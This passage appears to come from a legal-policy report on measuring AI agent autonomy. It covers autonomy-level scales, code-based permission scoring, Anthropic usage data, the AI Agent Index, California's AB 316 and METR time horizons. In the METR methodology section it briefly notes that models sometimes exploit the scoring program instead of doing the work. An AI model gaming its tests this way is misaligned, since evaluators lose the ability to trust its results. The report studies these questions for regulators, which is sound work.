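| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential step |
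| L5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report; the user can read its logs and has only an emergency off-switch |

The model and tools stay the same throughout the table, which supports the paper's main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a much more powerful agent asks for approval before every action. Feng and colleagues say the calculator agent has more autonomy but less "agency". By agency they mean the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the available tools.

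Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving scale instead. Their levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for "critical determinations". At A.4 it does everything alone "in certain circumstances". This wording resembles SAE level 4, but a car maker has to specify the circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't specify them, so two raters could reasonably disagree about the same product. They treat autonomy as separate from three other dimensions of an agent: its causal impact on its environment, the complexity of its goals and its generality.

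The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 commercial agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng's scale alongside an older one by Morris and colleagues. Both have a "consultant" level, but it is level 3 in Feng's scale, where the user is the consultant, and level 2 in Morris's, where the AI is. A contract or regulation that referred to a "level 3 agent" would be ambiguous unless it named the scale.

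Feng and colleagues also suggest that a third party, such as a government institute, issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and the third party would run its own tests. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment could invalidate the certificate. The certificate would give general-purpose agents something like the boundary that driving levels have, but developers who change their products every few weeks would need frequent renewals.

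The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation" to assign the level. The evaluator picks a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it is L5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needed to pass determines its level.

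This procedure doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of autonomy. Under that definition, a badly built agent that never consults anyone and gets most things wrong should count as highly autonomous, because its developer designed it to run without user involvement. But it would fail the unassisted round and receive a lower level, or none. The evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to ability. A regulator worried about unsupervised mistakes would be most interested in this kind of agent, which the test rates too low.

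### What "partial" autonomy is part of

The European Commission's 2020 white paper listed "partially autonomous behaviour" as a characteristic of AI. The phrase could mean that a system is autonomous in some tasks, in some circumstances or in some decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "partial autonomy" (A.2) concerns tasks, because the system carries out a range of them automatically while the principal must remain engaged and ready to take control. A level 4 car is autonomous in some circumstances, since it needs no driver on the roads it was built for. When a user chooses what program to write and an agent chooses how to write it, each makes some of the decisions.

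The distinction matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an accounting agent pays invoices below €500 by itself and refers larger ones to a manager. Overall, it is partly autonomous on any of these readings. But if it pays a fraudulent €300 invoice, nobody was involved in that payment, and the manager's careful review of larger invoices is irrelevant to it. The overall mix of payments with and without review is more useful to the provider, because it indicates how much of the work no one will see.

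### Reading permissions from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy without running the agents. They looked at ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to each other. Three researchers read each application's source code and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The last column shows how well the researchers agreed.

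| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration of the agents | Fixed sequence | No limit on their exchanges | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
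| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

The researchers did much of the scoring by looking up settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting called "human_input_mode", which a developer can set to always, never or terminate. The researchers scored terminate as middle autonomy. Seven of the ten applications got the higher score for never consulting the user.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

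κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that match. Pₑ is the share that would match if the raters assigned scores at random, using each score as often as they actually did. If 80% of pairs match and chance would give 44%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64. The study's overall kappa was also about 0.64, which is conventionally considered "substantial" agreement. Only orchestration and human in the loop reached that standard individually.

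The kappa of 0.30 for actions may understate how often the raters agreed. In the final agreed scores, eight of the ten applications were "higher" on actions and two were "middle". When nearly everything falls into one category, raters often match by chance, and kappa discounts those matches. If the individual ratings were spread like the agreed ones, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that about 78% of pairs matched. The same calculation for observability, where the applications split five and five, gives about 74%. So the raters may have agreed slightly more often on actions than on observability, despite the much lower kappa. A larger and more varied sample would show whether they did.

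Cihon and colleagues also couldn't learn everything an application can do from AutoGen's settings, because developers can add their own tools. The raters found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that helps a user. Even the "always" setting for human input doesn't guarantee that a person answered, because an agent with an automatic reply can carry on after a delay. In some applications, one sub-agent consulted a person while the other sub-agents worked unsupervised.

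A score combining all five attributes may also be invalid as a measure of autonomy in the legal sense. Recital 12 is about independence from people and doesn't mention impact, but actions and environment describe what an agent can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure that separately from autonomy, and Feng and colleagues count it largely as agency. On the combined score, an agent that asks permission for everything but can run any code might score about the same as one that asks for nothing but can only send reminders. The human-in-the-loop score alone is closer to the legal wording.

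Inspecting code to measure permission requires few resources and can't itself cause harm, and a provider can do it before release. Most of the developers in the sample had not changed AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so a regulator could learn a good deal from the defaults of a few popular frameworks. An injured person, however, would need access to the code and to any settings the user had changed.

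### How people use their permissions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed usage data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

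For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly and many were returning to work from the holidays.

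Turn length is an awkward measure of independence. A faster model would look less autonomous because it finishes the same work sooner, and one of Anthropic's own settings makes a model produce text 2.5 times as fast. A short turn can also do harm, since deleting a folder takes an instant. Still, turn length rose steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that users' growing trust and ambition were part of the cause, along with improvements to the product.

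Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction, and some may just have taken a while to change the default setting, which requires approval for every action.

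Anthropic concludes that the law shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product and benefits from less friction, but the experiment on silent defects supports the same conclusion. It is less clear whether interruption works better, because users can interrupt only what they notice, and the usage data don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

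Counts of approvals and interruptions also miss controls that people set beforehand. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) listed forbidden commands beforehand, steered agents during the work, and gave the result a "good enough" review afterwards. An agent that follows such a list may never ask for approval or be interrupted, so it would look independent in the logs even though a person had set its limits. A single user's preferences also vary. According to *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, a survey found that developers don't want one uniform level of control.

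In the wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which are harder to check. A Claude model classified each call by reading its context. In Anthropic's manual checks, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. However, it also says that customers may review the results later, where it can't see them, which would make the true figure higher. The sample gives extra weight to jobs that need many tool calls, and Anthropic can't separate real work from tests in it. Having a human in the loop in some way is also a much weaker condition than having one who understood the action and could have stopped it.

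Claude also scored groups of similar tool calls for autonomy, from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit got 7.7, and retrieving patients' medical records got 3.2. The prompt set no fixed criteria for each number, so a regulator couldn't use 7 as a cut-off. Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare actions with one another. A company would also have a conflict of interest if its own model graded the autonomy of its products and the grades had legal consequences.

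Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), measures who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users whom a classifier rated as experts got chains of about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

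This is the best available measure of "partial" autonomy in the sense of shared decisions. It also gives a reason not to treat independence as a sign of carelessness, since the people who delegated most per instruction seemed to understand the work best. However, the percentages count all decisions equally, whatever their consequences, so a harmful decision may be among the 20% or the 80%. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents are presumably most independent there.

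In its February study, Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, produced by the model, the user and the product together, rather than a fixed property of a model or system. If that is right, the autonomy referred to in Annex XIII isn't something a model has by itself. The Commission could still ask about the model's ability, or about the range of deployments its provider permits.

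### What the AI Agent Index adds

Anthropic's data cover one company. The AI Agent Index is broader, and its latest edition, presented at a conference in June 2026, describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues assigned Feng's levels from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved.

Levels varied with the type of product. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents, which click through websites for the user, were mostly at L4 to L5. Platforms where businesses build their own agents were at L1 to L2 during design, but the finished agents often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database. HubSpot's product, for example, requires approval by default, but its automatically triggered agents can work in the background without approval.

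Many products don't have a single level. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, and Perplexity is at L2 in ordinary use and L5 in its "deep research" mode. Anyone who needed a level for a legal purpose would have to choose among the product's highest level, its default level and the level in use at the time. The highest level is the cautious choice when deciding what oversight to build in, but only the level in use is relevant to an accident.

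Reviewers of the AI Agent Index found discrepancies in 37 of its 1,350 entries. This low rate doesn't show that the autonomy levels are reliable, because many entries are simple facts, such as a company's place of incorporation, and checking someone else's answer is easier than rating a product from scratch. The findings about controls depend less on judgment. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running autonomously. Whether a product had a stop button may be more useful to a claimant than whether it was rated L4 or L5. According to the index's *Further Details*, 13 agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

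### California's AB 316

California's legislators instead made the degree of autonomy irrelevant to one defense argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

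The statute still uses autonomy to define its scope, describing AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. As in the AI Act, that wording requires no particular level of autonomy. Once a system meets the definition, the defence fails whether the agent ran for five seconds or five days, so neither side has any reason to measure its autonomy for that purpose.

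The ban was a precaution. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, says that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the argument. As an example of an attempt, it cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

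Business groups objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *AB 316*. The final text lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. Claimants must still prove every element of their case.

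The difficult cases will probably be about foreseeability. "The agent did it by itself" is no longer a defence, but "no reasonable developer could have anticipated what the agent did" may still be one, and much of the same evidence would support both. Permissions also still matter when a court divides fault. A developer could show that its product asked for approval before deleting files and that the customer had switched the request off. The customer could answer that the requests were so frequent and trivial that nobody could have been expected to keep reading them.

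## Autonomy as ability: how long a task a model can finish alone

Records of permissions and approvals show how people used an agent, but not whether it would have finished the work alone. The best-known measure of that ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

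### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies mostly on experts' estimates.
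2. **Run the model on the same tasks.** METR picks a scaffold using a small practice set, then gives the agent six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and tokens. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes, because models sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the work.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.
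4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula, which simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

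Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to what METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The formula predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve (β = 1), the 80% horizon would be three hours.

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon, or a 99% one, but these are harder to measure. METR doesn't estimate the 80% horizon independently. Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves at long tasks it usually fails can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published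 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What the hours mean

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. METR states in its FAQ that the time horizon is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three hours.

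The horizon measures an agent's ability, not its independence or what it is permitted to do. It doesn't measure supervision either, because nobody helps the agent during the test.

A 50% success rate can mean that a model reliably succeeds at some tasks and reliably fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR reports this pattern for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. So a model is often either reliably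 good or reliably bad at a given job, and a court can't tell which from the horizon. Rerunning the job in question would be more informative.

Two further features limit what a lawyer can conclude from the number. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time. Every failure also scores zero, whether the agent stops and reports that it is stuck or deletes the files it was supposed to repair, although only the second is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

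### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

In its February 2026 progress report, METR called its task suite "nearly saturated", meaning the best models were solving most of it. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer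 than the original ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled about every four months.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. In one exercise, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another exercise, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

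One likely reason for the gap is that, during training, developers can automatically reward a model when its code passes a test. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to see whether the choice was good. The gap matters for "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII because an employee whom a company trusts to work alone usually has good judgment. A horizon based on automatically checked tasks probably overstates how well a model would do in that role. The judgment exercises don't produce a replacement figure, because "borderline above the bar" isn't a number of hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

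### How far the number can move

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR was also more likely to have guessed than measured how long the long tasks take humans.

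METR's March 2026 note recalculates the horizon under other reasonable assumptions. The table applies its results to Opus 4.6, along with one result from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Where the source gives only a percentage, the table gives the equivalent in hours.

| Assumption | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
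|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Other shapes of curve | Down to about 8 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 is plausible |
| Failed human attempts count towards task length | 15 to 18 hours |

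METR suspects that the drop on private tasks only shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the difference came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

The result in the 15-minute row is stranger: when METR took the model's real results and changed every failure on a short task to a success, the horizon got shorter. A logistic curve predicts that a capable model will succeed at trivial tasks almost every time. A few careless failures on those tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If a legal duty depended on the horizon, a developer could get below the threshold by making its model more reliable on short tasks.

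Errors in the human times are another weakness. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its contractors fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. That makes sense, because if all the tasks are really half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons halve and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

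Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time is the right scale. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

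This has little effect on current models, which passed the flat stretch long ago, and the new estimates for the strongest models in the data nearly match METR's. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that tasks longer than those in the present suite will keep getting harder at a steady rate. A legal threshold that happened to fall in another flat stretch would separate models that barely differ.

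Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model a unitless ability score. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons match METR's less closely. So METR's figures may be very good measures of software ability even if they don't correspond exactly to hours of work.

Cotra doubts that hours will remain a meaningful measure of ability for very long tasks. Splitting an hour of debugging one failing test among several people wouldn't help, but a month-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs that a team can share. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size by delegating to copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project to divide it well. If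 it works for many projects, 500-hour and 5,000-hour horizons could describe much the same ability.

### Horizons on companies' own work

METR's tasks were built for testing. AI companies can also look at the jobs their own employees give to agents, where the results are much less impressive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports on coding agents that its research staff used between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose. However, in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once. METR's test allows no such help, so not all of these successes show that the agent could finish alone. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain,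 so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports the sequel's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Success varied this much within one company's research department, so a single time horizon for "work" would hide large differences between tasks.

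*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data, and similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with the predictions of METR's trend. At 80% success, the predicted horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the trend predicts a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

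The gap is probably real but smaller than these ratios suggest. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed the figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The comparison also uses the 80% horizon, the less reliable of METR's two figures. If both figures describe the same kind of task, OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours on internal work, so the choice of success rate alone changes the answer by a factor of ten or more. Employees also know their own projects, so a job that would take METR's contractors a day may count as a two-hour job inside the company. Some tasks that researchers give to agents may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses.

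Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The horizon a lawyer should use depends on the question. A regulator asking whether a model could do something dangerous has good reason to look at its best performance on well-specified tasks, since a determined user can specify tasks well. A customer who relied on an agent to do a day's accounting unsupervised would want evidence from accounting tasks, which neither METR nor OpenAI provides.

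### A statute with a 24-hour trigger

Suppose a statute imposed extra duties on the provider of any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. This trigger would have at least four problems, although it looks as precise as the training-compute threshold and is closer to what people mean by autonomy.

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, below the 24-hour trigger, but its interval ran to 66 hours, far above it. The statute would have to specify whether the best estimate, the lower end or the upper end counts. Using the lower end would exempt models that probably belong in the class, while using the upper end would catch weak models that testers had measured badly. The trigger would also mark a fairly small difference in ability. With β at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 40% of 24-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a model exactly at the threshold.

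**The choice of tasks.** Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so switching from software to another field could change the result far more. The statute would therefore have to name a suite and a maintainer, who would want to keep the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But a provider that wanted to challenge its score would need to see the tasks it was scored on, so a court or an independent expert would have to inspect them in confidence.

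A routine revision of the test suite could change a model's legal status. METR re-estimated 14 models when it enlarged its suite in January 2026. METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 reports that the new figures mostly fell within the old intervals. But these intervals are so wide that a model near a legal threshold could still cross it.

METR tests each model with a scaffold (the software around the model) that it selects for that model, and it limits how many tokens the agent can use. A customer with a better scaffold or a larger token budget might get a longer time horizon from the same model. If the duty falls on the model's provider, the statute has to specify which scaffold counts. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold months after release because somebody else improved the scaffold.

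If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If legislators proposed a threshold that only the best model exceeded, and then negotiated for two years, the threshold would be 64 times too low to single out the frontier. Cotra puts the longer-run rate, from 2019 to 2025, at a little less than two doublings a year, which would still mean nearly 16-fold growth in two years. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviews every six months for their benchmark score. Such reviews would help, but with a four-month doubling time, horizons would nearly triple between them.

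Another problem is that a time horizon, unlike training compute, isn't available before the main training run. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and doesn't evaluate every important model. Its public list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A time horizon would be more useful in a rule that relied on it less. It ranks models tested on the same suite well, because errors in the human times affect all the models in much the same way. A statute could require closer review of any model that scores near the current leader, so that the threshold rises with the technology. A score above 24 hours could also work like the presumption in Article 51, starting an investigation that the provider can end by producing better evidence.

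For some purposes, regulators could ignore the curve and look at individual results. "This model completed 14 of 19 tasks that take a professional more than eight hours" is a claim another team can check by rerunning the tasks. It doesn't depend on β, and it is strong evidence that the model can sometimes do a day's software work alone. As in any capability evaluation, failure on the tasks would be weaker evidence that the model can't do such work.

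### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Developers have faced the same choice in their safety frameworks, which commit them to precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the pace of AI progress rather than a time horizon. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

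This threshold measures an effect people worry about, so it avoids the question of whether success on test tasks carries over to real work, but it isn't easier to apply. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR examined Anthropic's progress and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that interval. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, reading METR's public report, thinks the company has already crossed it.

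OpenAI has also measured an ability in human time, but as a goal. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so reaching the goal doesn't show that the system can work alone. OpenAI's response to a different risk is a better model for legislators. On 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack abilities in its Preparedness Framework, and it restricted work on the model without waiting for a firm result. A legal trigger that applies when a model might have reached a threshold can work even with a wide interval, because uncertainty leads to more caution instead of an argument about the best estimate.

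Outsiders may still be unable to check whether a developer has applied its own threshold correctly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. A regulator or claimant disputing those conclusions would need a legal power to see the redacted evidence.

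## Unpredictability before release: forecasting what a new model will be able to do

METR's time horizons describe existing models, but developers and regulators also have to plan for future ones, for example when they decide how much security a training run needs. Here, unpredictability means the error in forecasts of a model's abilities made before its developer trains or releases it. This is separate from how much a released model's behaviour varies. A model could give the same answer every time to a question that its developer didn't expect it to be able to answer.

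### Why regulators care

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and that testers may miss them because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all. They called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". Three leading models of the time, Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4, had already scored higher than forecasters predicted on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

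Sorting systems by use, as the AI Act mostly does, works best when people know what a system can do. If a model has an unexpected ability, people may exploit it outside the sectors the law singles out. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted thorough tests before release, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation. A rule based on that assumption would address unpredictability without anyone having to measure it.

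The problem includes failing to detect an ability as well as failing to forecast it. Better prompting, new tools and further training can add abilities after release, so a developer could forecast the release-day scores perfectly and still miss these gains. A forecast therefore has to specify the tools, the prompting and the date when someone will check it.

### What scaling laws can forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss is a measure of its average prediction error: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Scaling laws are formulas that forecast the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The standard form, which Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, adapt for their own work, is:

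loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs, then insert the N and D of a planned large run to forecast its error. These forecasts are accurate enough that developers use them to plan expensive runs.

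But loss is the average prediction error over an enormous amount of text, little of which involves the specific abilities a regulator cares about, such as finding flaws in software. Models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on particular tasks (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026). The standard formula also leaves out post-training.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

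In 2022, Wei and co-authors described tasks on which small models do no better than chance while larger ones succeed, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers call these abilities "emergent". If small models show no progress at all, forecasters have no trend to extend. Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that some apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

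Suppose a task requires an answer of ten tokens, all of which must be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The last column shows the corresponding probability for an answer of 100 tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Whole 10-token answer right | Whole 100-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost never |
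| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Models whose per-token accuracy rose steadily from 80% to 99% would appear to go from usually failing to usually succeeding if only complete answers were scored.

The token score is the better guide for a scientist who wants to know whether something changes abruptly inside the network. But anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct still sees a real jump. A payment with one wrong digit in a ten-digit account number doesn't reach the right person, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Legal consequences usually follow from complete results like these.

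The smooth curve is also of limited help to a forecaster, because a small error in predicting per-token accuracy becomes a larger relative error on longer answers. If a developer forecasts 95% accuracy per token and the model achieves 97%, the success rate on ten-token answers is 74% instead of 60%. On 100-token answers it is 4.8% instead of 0.6%, eight times the forecast.

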